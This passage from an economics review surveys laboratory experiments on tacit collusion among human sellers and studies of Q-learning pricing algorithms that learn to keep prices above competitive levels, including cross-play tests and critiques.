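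It is odd that displaying profits matters so much. When all sellers have the same known costs, anyone who sees a rival's output can already work out its profit. The display may simply draw attention to who is ahead. If the cause is imitation, the effect should be absent in the first round, when there is nobody to copy yet. Fiala and Suetens found no significant first-round effect, but for oligopolies this is weak evidence, because the estimate of −0.48 was about as large as the effect over whole games and far too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In public-goods games the first-round estimate was practically zero, which better supports imitation.

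Bigoni and Fort measured attention directly in four-seller Cournot markets that ran for 40 rounds. The screen hid each piece of information behind a box that opened only while the participant held the mouse over it. The main influence on participants' choices was the best reply to their rivals' earlier outputs, but those who looked at individual rivals' outputs also tended to copy the most successful rival, which made their markets more competitive. Looking may not have caused the copying, because participants chose what to look at and those already inclined to copy would have looked for someone to copy.

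At least one experiment found little imitation. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend (1999) showed sellers in two- and three-seller markets their rivals' actions and profits while making the market harder to understand, expecting confused sellers to copy. The sellers were "rather reluctant to imitate". Output rose as the task got harder but stayed far from the competitive level.

At least one case outside the laboratory fits Stigler's prediction. In October 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that individual concrete firms charged, hoping to make the market more transparent, and prices rose by 15 to 20 percent. This contradicts the laboratory results less than it seems to, because the authority published the firms' prices, not their profits, and firms in one industry may also be able to talk to each other. *Firm-specific information and explicit collusion in experimental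 oligopolies* (Gomez-Martinez, Onderstal and Sonnemans, 2016) found that individual data made Cournot markets very competitive when sellers could not communicate but less competitive when they could.

Sellers can also signal by choosing whether to disclose information. In *Endogenous information disclosure in experimental oligopolies* (Kopányi and Kopányi-Peuker, 2015), sellers who chose to share information produced significantly less than those who refused. Those who refused also produced more than sellers in markets where no information was available, so a lack of information from a rival is apparently a worse sign when the rival could have shared it.

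### What changes over 1,200 rounds

Most of these experiments lasted 40 to 60 rounds, but Daniel Friedman (not the James Friedman behind the Friedman index) and colleagues ran theirs for 1,200 rounds of four seconds each. They placed 72 students in markets with two or three sellers and gave them new partners after every 400 rounds. Participants saw everyone's output and profit, but all they knew about how the market worked was that the payoff rule was the same for everyone, never changed and depended on the group's choices. If anything, such feedback should encourage people to copy the most profitable rival.

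The price was 120/Q, with a cost of 10 per unit. Each seller in a duopoly would produce 6 units under competition, 3 at the Nash equilibrium and 0.1, the smallest output allowed, at the joint-profit maximum. This demand curve makes deviating from full collusion more tempting than the straight-line demand in the earlier examples. The Friedman index is about 0.72 for two sellers and 0.49 for three, compared with 0.89 and 0.75 for straight-line demand.

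For the first 50 rounds the markets behaved as the shorter experiments would predict, with a median duopoly output of 4.54. Output then fell past the Nash level without stopping, reaching a median of 0.28 in the last 400 rounds. With three sellers, where the competitive output was 4 and the Nash output 2.67, the median fell from 3.46 in the first 50 rounds to 2.08 in the last 400.

Sellers also changed how they adjusted their output. In the first 50 rounds, a duopolist that had produced less than its rival closed about 60 percent of the gap in the next round, as if copying the more profitable seller, while the larger producer did not make a similar cut. By the last 50 rounds, sellers moved about a third of the way towards their rival's output, even when the rival had produced less. Throughout the session, they also followed win-continue, lose-reverse to some degree.

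A seller can punish a rival for raising output by matching both its increases and its cuts. In the linear example, a seller that abandons the joint-profit maximum for its best one-round reply earns 153 more at first. If its rival then matches the new output, the seller earns 306 less per round than it did at the joint-profit maximum. If the seller cuts its output back, the rival does too.

Participants' behaviour fits this account. After someone deviated from collusion, the market nearly always went through a spell of competition before collusion resumed. In duopolies, the average collusive spell grew from 24 rounds in the first block of 400 to 174 in the last, and the time needed to restore collusion after a deviation fell from 68 rounds to 14. With three sellers, the average spell also grew, from 3 rounds to 67, but restoring collusion still took about 90 rounds in the last block. One reason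 three sellers find it harder to restore collusion is that a rival who matches an increase may also punish a third seller who did nothing wrong.

None of this required participants to understand the one-round game. Friedman and colleagues paid some of them to answer questions about it afterwards by choosing the more profitable of two outputs. All 12 duopolists knew they could profit by deviating from a collusive output, but none realised that, against a rival producing the Nash output, the Nash output was more profitable than the largest possible output. None of the 12 participants in three-seller markets got the equivalent question right. They could hardly have threatened to return to the Nash output, as sellers do in the standard theory, without knowing what it was.

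Participants may not have needed much foresight either. Friedman and colleagues simulated sellers that mixed copying, matching and win-continue, lose-reverse in the proportions estimated from the last 50 rounds, with some random choices. The simulated duopolies had a median output of 0.37, close to the participants' 0.28, so rules that use only the last few rounds can produce nearly the same result. But participants had shorter punishments and longer collusive spells than the simulated sellers, which suggests to Friedman and colleagues that participants were also looking ahead. The collapse of collusion in the last few rounds of a block supports this interpretation.

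Having more time to think does not seem to explain the change, because people behaved much the same here, where fifty rounds took less than four minutes, as in earlier experiments, where they took over an hour. The prospect of a long future is not enough by itself either, because sellers had 400 rounds ahead of them at the start of every block and competed hard only in the first. They began each new block cautiously but reached collusion sooner than before. The difference between blocks was their experience, which they carried over to partners they had never played. That makes the later blocks a rough human counterpart to separately trained models meeting in a market. The comparison is only rough because each participant's partners all came from the same pool of six people, who may have picked up habits from one another.

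In *From Imitation to Collusion*, a comment that shares the original paper's main title, Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015) repeated the experiment with two and four sellers. They kept the 1,200 rounds, the feedback and the hidden payoffs, but used the linear market from the first section and kept the same sellers together throughout. With two sellers, average output per seller fell from 37.2 units in the first 50 rounds to 29.3 in the last 400, below the Nash output of 33. With four, it fell from 29.1 to 22.2, still above the Nash output of 19.8, and stopped falling after about 600 rounds.

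The next table converts average profits in both experiments into the collusion index. Negative values can't be compared between rows, because the competitive outcome scores about −8 in the linear duopoly and about −1 in Friedman and colleagues' duopoly.

| Experiment | Sellers | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 1–400 | Rounds 401–800 | Rounds 801–1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues | 2 | −0.42 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
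| Friedman and colleagues | 3 | −0.16 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Oechssler and colleagues | 2 | −2.65 | −1.50 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Oechssler and colleagues | 4 | −1.27 | −1.22 | −0.85 | −0.77 |

In Friedman and colleagues' three-seller markets, sellers captured on average only about a quarter of the extra profit available from collusion. The researchers' description of these markets as reaching "deep into collusive territory" fits one group, which colluded perfectly in the last block. Even the duopolies look less collusive by average profit than by median output, because some pairs never reached collusion.

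The replication's averages can be misleading because individual markets behaved differently. Three of the six duopolies sustained the joint-profit maximum of 24.75 units per seller and the other three settled near the Nash output of 33, so the average of 29.3 describes neither group. Of the six four-seller markets, three stayed near the competitive outcome and three reached Nash at least some of the time. One of the latter came close to the joint-profit maximum around round 800 but later returned to Nash. Oechssler and colleagues found this clustering around the benchmarks striking because the participants had no way to calculate them.

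Three of the six duopolies formed lasting cartels and none of the six four-seller markets did, but with so few markets, that difference is weak evidence by itself. If three collusive markets fell at random among the twelve, all three would be duopolies one time in eleven. The stronger evidence that four sellers rarely collude, even in long markets, is how far their output stayed above the Nash level and its agreement with the shorter experiments.

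The feedback treatments that Fiala and Suetens pooled lasted 43 rounds on average and none went beyond 120, so they mostly cover the period in which people still copy the most profitable rival. In both long experiments, sellers saw everyone's profits throughout, and many pairs learned to collude anyway. Neither experiment included a version that hid those profits. Hiding them might have brought collusion sooner by removing the temptation to copy the top earner, or delayed it by making it harder to notice that everyone earned more when output fell.

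## Human sellers with unequal costs, and what talking adds

Nearly all the sellers described so far had the same costs as their rivals, so an equal split was an obvious way to share the gains from coordination. Sellers with different costs must also work out how much each should hold back. They often fail to do this without talking, at least when they choose quantities.

### Dividing the gain

Suppose that in the Cournot market from the first section, where the price is 100 − Q, one seller's units cost 1 each and the other's cost 13. At the Nash equilibrium, the low-cost seller makes 37 units and the high-cost seller makes 25. If they cut total output from 62 units to 50, the price rises from 38 to 50, and both can be better off, depending on how they divide the 50 units.

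| Arrangement | Low-cost output | High-cost output | Low-cost profit | High-cost profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 37 | 25 | 1,369 | 625 |
| Equal shares of 50 units | 25 | 25 | 1,225 | 925 |
| Both cut by the same percentage | 29.8 | 20.2 | 1,462 | 746 |
| Both cut by 6 units | 31 | 19 | 1,519 | 703 |
| Joint-profit maximum | 49.5 | 0 | 2,450 | 0 |

Splitting output equally, the natural choice for identical sellers, leaves the low-cost seller with less profit than at the Nash equilibrium. Maximizing joint profit requires the high-cost seller to shut down, which it has no reason to do unless its rival can pay it. Both sellers gain if the low-cost seller makes between 28 and 33 of the 50 units, but they disagree about where in that range to settle. Cutting output by the same percentage and cutting it by the same number of units both seem fair, but one rule is better for one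 seller and the other rule is better for its rival.

Each seller's temptation to deviate also depends on how they divide the cut in output. If the sellers threaten to return to Nash play after a deviation, equal percentage cuts are sustainable only if the discount factor is at least 0.50 for the low-cost seller and 0.37 for the high-cost seller. With equal cuts in units, the minimums are 0.35 for the low-cost seller and 0.51 for the high-cost seller.

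Theorists disagree about which seller is harder to keep in a collusive arrangement. Mason (2018), in *An Experimental Analysis of the Complications in Colluding when Firms are Asymmetric*, argues that it is the low-cost seller, which would accept a large cut in output only if it got more than its Nash share of the total. Ivaldi and colleagues, as summarised by Davies and Olczak (2008) in *Tacit versus Overt Collusion*, expect it to be the high-cost seller, because it gains more from undercutting and has less to fear from retaliation.

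### Pairs with different costs

*Duopoly Behavior in Asymmetric Markets* (Mason, Phillips and Nowell, 1992) found that pairs of sellers with unequal costs cooperated less than pairs with equal costs, and their choices took longer to stabilise. The experiment compared 25 unequal pairs with 19 pairs in which both sellers had low costs and 21 in which both had high costs. The sellers chose quantities for at least 35 rounds. Partners sat in different rooms, and an experimenter carried their choices between them on slips of paper.

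Mason later used the data from the low-cost and mixed pairs to estimate each kind of seller's long-run output. The estimate for the low-cost pairs was 29.2 units per seller, compared with 32 at Nash and 24 at the joint-profit maximum, which gives a collusion index of about 0.6. For the mixed pairs, the estimates were 33.2 units for the low-cost seller, below its Nash output of 36, and 24.5 for the high-cost seller, slightly above its Nash output of 24. At these outputs, the low-cost seller earns about 2 percent less than at Nash and the high-cost seller about 12 percent more.

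Mason concludes that the small, high-cost producer spoils its rival's attempts to cooperate. He sees the same pattern in the oil cartel OPEC, where in 1982 Iran produced about twice its quota while Saudi Arabia, the largest member, stayed below its own. The experiment shows that mixed pairs hardly cooperated, but it is weak evidence that the high-cost seller was responsible. The standard errors in these pairs are 2.0 units for the low-cost sellers and 4.3 for the high-cost sellers, so neither group's output is clearly different from the Nash level.

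Impatience probably doesn't explain the failure. After round 35, each game continued with a probability of 0.8 per round. If both sellers in a mixed pair had cut output by the same percentage to reach the monopoly total, the low-cost seller would have needed a discount factor of only about 0.52 to keep cooperating, and the high-cost seller 0.38. Mason suggests that high-cost sellers may be less patient than others, but the participants did not choose their costs, so it is hard to see why those with high costs would be less patient.

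He also suggests that people dislike unequal earnings. At Nash, the low-cost seller earned more than twice as much as its rival, so it may have been willing to give up some profit, while the high-cost seller was unwilling to fall further behind. A later study, *Collusion and bargaining in asymmetric Cournot duopoly* (Fischer and Normann, 2018), gives this some support. Mixed pairs essentially played Nash when they could not talk. When they could, the high-cost sellers gained at the expense of the low-cost ones. Low-cost sellers earned more if they had won their role in a contest than if they had received it at random, as one would expect if people find an earned advantage fairer.

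Knowing each other's profits doesn't solve the problem of how sellers with unequal costs should divide the market. *Information And Cost Asymmetry In Experimental Duopoly Markets* (Mason and Phillips, 1997) compared pairs in which both sellers' profits were common knowledge with pairs in which each seller knew only its own. Common knowledge made pairs with equal costs more cooperative. In pairs with unequal costs, it shifted production towards the low-cost seller but left total output unchanged. Fiala and Suetens found that sellers compete harder when they see rivals' profits, but their oligopoly data covered only markets with at least three sellers, so their finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the result for equal-cost pairs.

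Even a small difference in costs may prevent coordination. *Cournot meets Bayes-Nash* (2024) reports that duopolists with identical costs achieved partial collusion over many rounds, as in earlier experiments. When costs differed slightly, average outputs were very close to the Nash prediction. A slight difference barely changes the gain from deviating, so coordination more likely failed because the sellers no longer had an obvious equal split.

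### Contrary evidence

The results are less consistent when sellers choose prices. Dugar and Mitra (2009), in *The Size of the Cost Asymmetry and Bertrand Competition*, found that prices rose further above the Nash level as the cost gap narrowed, which suggests a gradual effect. Davies and Olczak describe a 2008 experiment in which Miguel Fonseca and Hans-Theo Normann varied how much each seller could produce. Prices were highest with two equal sellers, followed by two unequal sellers, three equal sellers and three unequal sellers. Unequal capacity lowered prices, but by less than adding a third seller did.

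*Collusion in experimental bertrand duopolies with convex costs* (Argenton and Müller, 2012) found no sign that symmetric pairs colluded more. If anything, pairs with unequal costs reached higher prices and profits. In these markets each extra unit cost more to make than the last, and the 2009 working paper of the same title notes that such markets have many one-round Nash equilibria. Sellers may therefore be able to reach a higher price without resisting any temptation to undercut. Learning algorithms have also departed from the usual pattern. *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (Martin, Normann and colleagues, 2025) found that algorithms in Cournot duopolies competed harder when they were symmetric than when they were very unequal.

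The broadest comparison finds almost no effect of asymmetry. Engel (2015), in *Tacit Collusion*, combined 657 treatments from 140 papers and scored each from 0 (the competitive outcome) to 100 (the joint-profit maximum). Asymmetric markets scored 1.5 points lower than symmetric ones, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way after allowing for similarities between treatments from the same paper. By comparison, markets with four sellers scored 26 points lower than duopolies.

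Part of this null result may come from the scale, on which sellers with unequal costs score higher than identical sellers even when neither pair coordinates. In a Cournot market like the one above, two identical sellers score 67 at Nash, while the sellers with costs of 1 and 13 score 75. Mason's estimates of long-run output would put the mixed pairs at about 80 and the low-cost pairs at about 78, even though the low-cost pairs cooperated more.

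Engel also warns that pooling such different experiments can make opposite findings cancel out. The symmetry result does not hold in all markets, but it is fairly consistent in Cournot duopolies, where several experiments compared symmetric and asymmetric pairs directly or found Nash play in asymmetric pairs.

### What sellers lose by staying silent

If unequal sellers fail because they can't agree on a division, talking should help them more than it helps equal sellers. Harrington, Hernan Gonzalez and Kujal (2016) tested this in *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion*. Their 242 participants sold identical goods for at least 40 rounds, and each seller chose a price and a limit on how much it would sell. Some could not communicate, some could announce a non-binding price, and the rest had a minute of free written chat before each round.

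In every market, the sellers together could make 24 units at a cost of 10 each, and any further units cost 54 each. Equal pairs had 12 low-cost units apiece, while unequal pairs had 18 and 6. Both splits gave a Nash price of 54 or 55, so the inequality could matter only if the sellers tried to collude. The most profitable common price was 102. The table shows average prices in rounds 21 to 40. Harrington and colleagues did not run the combinations marked with a dash.

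| Sellers | No communication | Price announcements | Written chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, equal | 69.5 | 79.5 | 98.9 |
| Two, unequal | 63.0 | 70.6 | 99.5 |
| Three, equal | 56.3 | 57.7 | – |
| Four, equal | – | 59.2 | 93.4 |

Prices were about 29 points lower without chat than with it when the two sellers had equal costs, and about 37 points lower when their costs were unequal. Chat brought prices close to the monopoly level in every kind of market where sellers could use it.

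Announcements helped only some of the equal pairs coordinate. Five of the twelve settled on identical high prices, and another five stayed near the competitive price apart from failed attempts to raise it. Because the results varied so much, the average increase of 10 points is not statistically significant. The smaller increase for unequal pairs is significant. However, these pairs charged the same price in only about 3 of the last 20 rounds, compared with 9 for equal pairs, and none earned profits that were both high and steady. Harrington and colleagues think the unequal pairs' higher average prices may reflect failed attempts to collude.

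One reason they give is that unequal sellers may want to charge the same price but sell different amounts, and the sellers could announce only prices. That cannot be the whole explanation, because equal shares were good for both sellers, unlike in the Cournot example. If both had charged 102 and split the buyers equally, each would have earned 1,152 more per round than at the Nash price of 54. But without chat, they rarely settled on equal shares.

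With chat, seven of the twelve pairs with unequal costs charged identical prices near 102, and three others found different arrangements. One pair took turns serving the whole market at 102. In another, the low-cost seller charged 90 while its rival charged 82 and limited its sales to 42 units, which left 18 for the low-cost seller. Each earned 1,440. Two sellers seem unlikely to find that arrangement through prices alone.

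With three or more sellers, announcements do not remove the strategic uncertainty that Martínez-Martínez and Normann described. Harrington and colleagues point out that if one of three sellers announces a high price, the second may believe the announcement but not know whether the third believes it.

*Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) tested how talking affects collusion in markets with two, four, six and eight sellers. All sellers had zero costs, and 300 simulated buyers each bought one unit from the cheapest seller at any price up to 100. Six groups of each size played 29 rounds without communicating, then 24 rounds with a minute of written chat before each. The table shows the average selling price and the lowest discount factor that sustains full collusion in theory.

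| Sellers | Price without talk | Price with talk | Gain from talk | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43.2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75.3 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 62.5 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54.1 | 0.875 |

Talk raised the price in all 24 markets, even though sellers could not enforce agreements and so had the same incentive to undercut as before. After the first 20 rounds of each phase, the game continued with a probability of 0.83 per round. In standard theory, that is high enough for four sellers to keep the price at 100 without talking, but slightly too low for eight. Yet the average price was 6 with four sellers who could not talk and 55 with eight who could. Talking mattered far more here than whether the continuation probability was above the theoretical threshold.

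The gain from talking was largest with four sellers, because two could already keep prices fairly high without talking, and larger groups colluded less well even when they talked. The evidence for this peak is modest, since the gain for four sellers differs from the gain for two at only the 5.5 percent level, and the gains for six and eight do not differ significantly from the gain for two.

If real firms also gain most from talking when silent coordination fails, illegal cartels should be common in markets where tacit collusion is rare. Davies and Olczak found that prosecuted cartels had six members on average, often of very different sizes. Prosecuted cartels are a biased sample, though, since firms that can coordinate silently have little reason to risk forming a cartel.

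Engel's meta-analysis also finds that written chat increases collusion by about 25 points on his scale, and that announcing prices or quantities increases it by about 15. It finds no effect of face-to-face talk, although earlier experiments had found that such talk kept prices high. This is another reason to be cautious about its null result on asymmetry.

Sellers who have talked can keep prices high after they can no longer talk. Fonseca and Normann ran six more four-seller markets in which participants could chat in the first phase but not in the second. The average price in the second phase was 67, compared with 6 in the four-seller markets that began without chat. The difference is significant only at the 5.5 percent level, and prices varied widely between groups. Practice alone does not explain the difference, because groups that could not talk in either phase averaged less than 6 in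 the second. The sellers who had talked earlier could no longer reassure each other, but they already knew which price the others had agreed to charge.

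## Pricing programs that learn by trial and error

The human sellers in these experiments usually knew the demand and their own costs. The simplest learning programs are given neither, cannot communicate, and treat a rival's price like any other market data. Even so, Calvano and colleagues found that two such programs can learn to keep prices well above the Nash level and to retaliate when the other cuts its price. But each pair had learned together over hundreds of thousands of rounds, and most of what a program had learned did not carry over when it faced a rival from another pair.

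### How Q-learning works

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for every state, or situation it can be in, and a column for every action. In their main market, two sellers each choose among 15 prices, and the state is the pair of prices from the previous round, so each table has 225 rows and 3,375 entries. The entry Q(s, a) is the program's estimate of the total profit, now and later, from charging price a in state s and choosing the best prices afterwards.

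In each round the program finds the row for the current state and usually charges the price with the highest entry. It then receives a profit, π, and reaches a new state, s′. It uses these to change a single entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (π + δ × highest entry in row s′).

Here δ is the discount factor, and the learning rate α sets how much weight new experience gets. Suppose the old entry is 6.00, the profit is 0.33, the highest entry in the next row is 6.20, α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. The new experience is worth 0.33 + 0.95 × 6.20 = 6.22, so the entry rises to 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × 6.22, or about 6.03.

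The last term lets a program learn that a price cut is costly. If the rival responds to cuts by charging less, the rows that follow a cut fill with low entries, which gradually lower the estimated value of cutting.

A program that always picked the highest entry would never learn about the other prices, so the programs explore by charging a random price with probability e^(−βt) in round t. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, β was 0.000004, so about 67 percent of prices were still random after 100,000 rounds and about 2 percent after a million.

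### What pairs learn when they train together

The main market is the one with somewhat different goods, described in the first section. Each unit costs 1 to make, and the threat of Nash play can sustain the joint-profit maximum at any discount factor above roughly 0.40. The programs' discount factor was 0.95.

Calvano and colleagues varied the learning rate and how quickly exploration faded, and ran 1,000 sessions at each of 10,000 combinations. They counted a session as finished when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. In the middle of the range, this took 850,000 rounds on average, which a computer can run in seconds but which would take about eight years if each round lasted five minutes. The average collusion index was between 0.70 and 0.90 at every combination.

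Adding sellers lowered the index here too, but only mildly, from 0.85 with two sellers to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Four human sellers, by contrast, seldom stay above Nash. Some of the programs' decline may come from harder learning rather than harder coordination, because the table grows to about 50,000 entries with three sellers and 750,000 with four while the amount of exploration stays the same. With more exploration, three sellers reached about 0.75.

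Unequal costs also reduced collusion less than they do among people. When one program's cost stayed at 1 and the other's fell to 0.50, the index dropped to 0.76, and at a cost of 0.25 it was still 0.71. The less efficient seller gained proportionally more from collusion. Calvano and colleagues think this split of the gains explains much of the drop, since joint profit is highest when the efficient seller expands, and the programs cannot pay each other to accept that. Random entry and exit by one seller disrupted collusion more, bringing the index below 0.60.

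Calvano and colleagues also ran the forced-deviation test described in the first section. Once a pair of programs had settled, they made one program charge whatever price would earn it the most in a single round, then let it return to its own strategy in the next. The rival cut its price in the round after the deviation, and both programs then raised their prices back to the earlier level, usually within five to seven rounds. The deviation was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

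Small price cuts were especially informative because both programs then went below the forced price before returning to their earlier prices. This makes sense as punishment, but not as a simple drift back to those prices. The programs never learned to punish forever. A pair that did would have become stuck at low prices as soon as one of them explored during training.

### Pairing programs that trained apart

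Each program in these sessions had adapted to one particular rival. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, tested what happens when that rival is replaced. They trained pairs in almost the same market, at eight cost levels, and got an average index between 0.70 and 0.87. They then took one program from each of two training runs that differed only in their random numbers, froze both strategies and put them in a market together. Profits fell to about the Nash level on average, and playing more rounds did not raise them.

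They also paired each program with a new rival whose costs differed from those of its training rival. The index was 72 percent lower on average than in training. Oddly, it fell most when the two sellers' costs were equal or nearly equal. When the cost gap was large, the low-cost seller often earned well above its Nash profit, which raised the average but is weak evidence of coordination.

A small example shows how two successful strategies can fail when paired. Programs A and B each charge 4 as long as both sellers charged 4 in the last round. After any other outcome, A charges 1 until both sellers charge 1 in the same round, and then returns to 4. B follows the same rule with a punishment price of 2. Each program recovers from a price cut within a few rounds when it plays a copy of itself. But when A plays B, they charge 1 and 2 forever after the first deviation from 4, because the matching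 prices that would end either punishment never occur.

Calvano and colleagues ran a similar test but let the programs keep learning after they met, so the new pairs were in effect training together. The index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then rose again. The new pairs settled at a somewhat lower level than before, in less than a tenth of the original training time. Eschenbaum and colleagues also found that continued learning restored most of the coordination, although they doubt that firms could wait that long in a real market.

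Eschenbaum and colleagues report another remedy. They let each program observe only its own last price. At the higher cost levels, the programs still learned to charge high prices, which barely changed when they faced new rivals. They call this robust collusion, but a program that never observes its rival's price cannot punish a price cut once its strategy is frozen, and it will charge the same prices whoever it faces. The high prices therefore survive almost automatically, and their survival is not a sign of tacit coordination. When the programs resumed learning, their profits fell, as one would expect if undercutting had been profitable all along.

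In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025), programs chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5 for identical goods that cost nothing to produce. They sold to 60 simulated buyers who would pay up to 4. Werner ranked the trained programs as a cautious firm might, by their profit from every possible starting state and how close they came to the best reply. In two-seller markets, the 100 best had all learned the same strategy, called win-stay lose-shift. It charges 4 if both sellers charged 4 or both charged 1 in the last round, and 1 otherwise.

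Werner did not pair these programs across training runs, but their strategy implies that if one had charged 4 and the other 1, both would charge 1 in the next round and 4 in the round after. Firms that never contacted each other could thus end up with compatible programs by applying the same sensible test. This approach may not work as well in more complex markets. Among the best three-seller programs, only 26 percent had this exact strategy, and 53 percent used longer punishments, most of them unique to the rivals they had trained with.

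### Coordination or a failure to learn

Several researchers doubt that the programs coordinate, even when they train together. Abada and Lambin (*Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, 2023) argue that programs can appear to collude because they explored too little. Suppose a program has tried a certain price cut only a few times, and its rival happened to charge a low random price just afterwards. The program's estimate of the cut's value is then too low. Once exploration ends, it never tries the cut again, so the error stays. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (*Artificial Collusion*) examined the inner workings of Calvano and colleagues' program and saw no immediate reason for alarm.

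Others attribute high prices to the update rule. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of these papers. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes compared programs that update only their estimate for the price they charged with programs that also update their estimates for prices they could have charged. In a market with identical goods, the first kind reached high prices, while the second quickly converged to the Nash equilibrium. Banchio and Mantegazza traced such results to coupling, in which two programs' estimates begin to move together and the programs periodically cooperate at the same time. Coupling can occur even in programs without memory.

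Kasberger and colleagues found that programs playing the prisoner's dilemma can learn to cooperate even when either would earn more by always defecting. In one version, each player earned 48 if both cooperated and 25 if both defected, while a lone defector earned 50 and a lone cooperator 12. Many programs learned to cooperate only after a round in which both had defected. Two such programs alternate between 48 and 25, an average of 36.5. If one of them always defected instead, it would alternate between 50 and 25, an average of 37.5. The pattern probably starts after a long run of mutual defection, when both programs happen to lower their estimates for defecting below those for cooperating at about the same time. Both then cooperate and earn 48, which reinforces cooperating after mutual defection.

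Calvano and colleagues had anticipated the objection and tested whether prices stayed high when the programs could not coordinate. When they removed the programs' memory, the index fell to little more than 0.12, a level that can arise simply because the 15 available prices do not include the exact Nash price. When they instead made the programs less patient, with a discount factor of 0.35, the index was 0.16. The index rose slightly at even lower discount factors. Theory does not predict this rise, and they attribute it to a side effect on learning.

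They also calculated the best possible reply to each program's final strategy. In about half the sessions, both programs were already playing that reply at the prices they had settled into. Across all sessions, the average program gave up only 0.2 percent of its profit by not playing the best reply, so there was little profit from undercutting that the programs had failed to find.

The effect of more exploration varies across games, whereas one would expect a uniform effect if high prices were merely a mistake. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) lists a low exploration rate among the conditions that help such programs cooperate. But when Kasberger and colleagues increased exploration fiftyfold, cooperation rose in the games where it was easiest to sustain and fell in most of the others. For example, with a discount factor of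 0.90 and an R of 40, it fell from about 40 percent to 20 percent.

The forced price cuts and the best-reply calculations are good evidence that most of Calvano and colleagues' pairs of programs had learned to coordinate. But the critics have shown that similar programs can reach high prices without coordinating, and that changing the update rule may be enough to remove those high prices. The dispute also matters for programs that trained separately, because learned punishments are largely specific to one rival, while a high price that doesn't depend on the rival's behavior can survive any new pairing.

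### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that prices can stay high even when neither seller threatens the other and neither makes a mistake. In this theoretical result, one seller uses a no-regret program, which in the long run earns about as much as the best single price would have earned against the prices its rival actually charged. The other seller chooses a pricing policy that does well against that program. Prices then end up far above the competitive level, even if the second seller's policy does not depend on the first seller's prices. Quanta Magazine covered the result in *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025).

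A simple market shows why. One buyer a day pays up to 100 and buys from the cheaper of two sellers, whose costs are zero. Seller B sets its price at random each day, charging at least x with probability 37/x for any x between 37 and 100. If seller A charges 50, it makes the sale on 74 percent of days and earns 37 a day on average. If it charges just under 100, it makes the sale on about 37 percent of days and earns the same average. A slight change in B's odds can make the higher price more profitable, and A's program will then learn to charge it.

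B is then cheaper on the other 63 percent of days and also earns about 37 on average. The buyer pays about 74 on average, although the Nash price is zero. B cannot earn more by fixing a single price, because A's program would learn to undercut that price. A has no better reply to B's prices either. B draws its prices without looking at A's, so it never punishes A for any price A sets.

The collusion index in this market would be about 0.74, but the other sellers would not retaliate if one were forced to cut its price. Buyers pay the high price even though this is not tacit coordination. The sellers' programs also do not need to be trained together. This is awkward for regulators because each program looks reasonable by itself.

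### Programs and people in the same market

Werner put people into the same market as the Q-learning programs, whereas Calvano and colleagues had studied only programs. Each round had a 95 percent chance of being followed by another, to match the programs' discount factor. Participants played three games, each against people they had not met before. The programs had finished learning, so their strategies were fixed. The table shows average market prices, where the Nash price is 1 and the price that maximizes joint profit is 4.

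| Sellers in the market | Two sellers | Three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| People only, first game | 2.14 | 1.57 |
| People only, third game | 2.84 | 2.40 |
| People only, all games | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| One program, the rest people | 2.61 | 1.32 |
| Two programs and one person | – | 2.48 |
| Programs only | 3.97 | 2.26 |

In Werner's experiments, two programs that had trained together almost reached the monopoly price, but pairs of people did not. With three sellers, programs kept prices higher than people did only until the people had gained some experience. Adding a third seller lowered the price by 1.71 among programs and by 0.44 among experienced people, so the number of sellers had a larger effect on programs. Calvano and colleagues had guessed the opposite after comparing their results with other researchers' experiments. But their goods were differentiated, while Werner's were identical,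 which makes undercutting more tempting as sellers are added.

A program that had trained with other programs did no better with a person than a second person did (the difference between 2.61 and 2.48 is not statistically significant). With two people and one program, the price fell almost to the Nash equilibrium price, because the program returned to high prices only if both people acted together, which they seldom did.

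Some participants learned to exploit the programs. After a round in which everyone has charged 1, win-stay lose-shift returns to 4. A seller that charges 3 in the round when the program returns to 4 gets all 60 buyers and earns 180. The program then punishes, everyone charges 1, and the cycle can begin again. With two sellers, the exploiter alternates between earning 180 and 30, an average of 105, compared with 120 from steady cooperation. With three, the exploiter alternates between 180 and 20, an average of 100, compared with 80. Werner estimates that about 29 percent of participants played this way in both kinds of market, although it was more profitable than cooperation only with three sellers. He estimates that 61 percent of those facing one program and 48 percent of those facing two cooperated.

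Kasberger and colleagues found a different ranking when they compared people with Q-learning programs in 12 versions of the prisoner's dilemma, using three values of R and four discount factors. At the standard settings, people cooperated more than the programs in all 12 versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. When R was 40 and the discount factor was 0.75, people cooperated about 60 percent of the time and the programs less than 1 percent. The programs cooperated more than people only when they explored much more, and then only in the two easiest versions, by 2 to 4 percentage points.

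Differences in temptation cannot explain the disagreement, because the formula in the first section gives the same threshold for Werner's two-seller market and the dilemma with an R of 40. In both, threats of Nash play can sustain full cooperation at any discount factor of at least 0.40. The programs' training is a more likely cause. Werner chose the learning settings that produced the best program, and exploration faded so slowly that more than a third of that program's moves were still random after 100 million rounds. But Werner reports similar results at other settings, so training may not be the whole explanation. Experience probably matters too, since Kasberger and colleagues' own participants could play up to 15 games, compared with three in Werner's main experiment.

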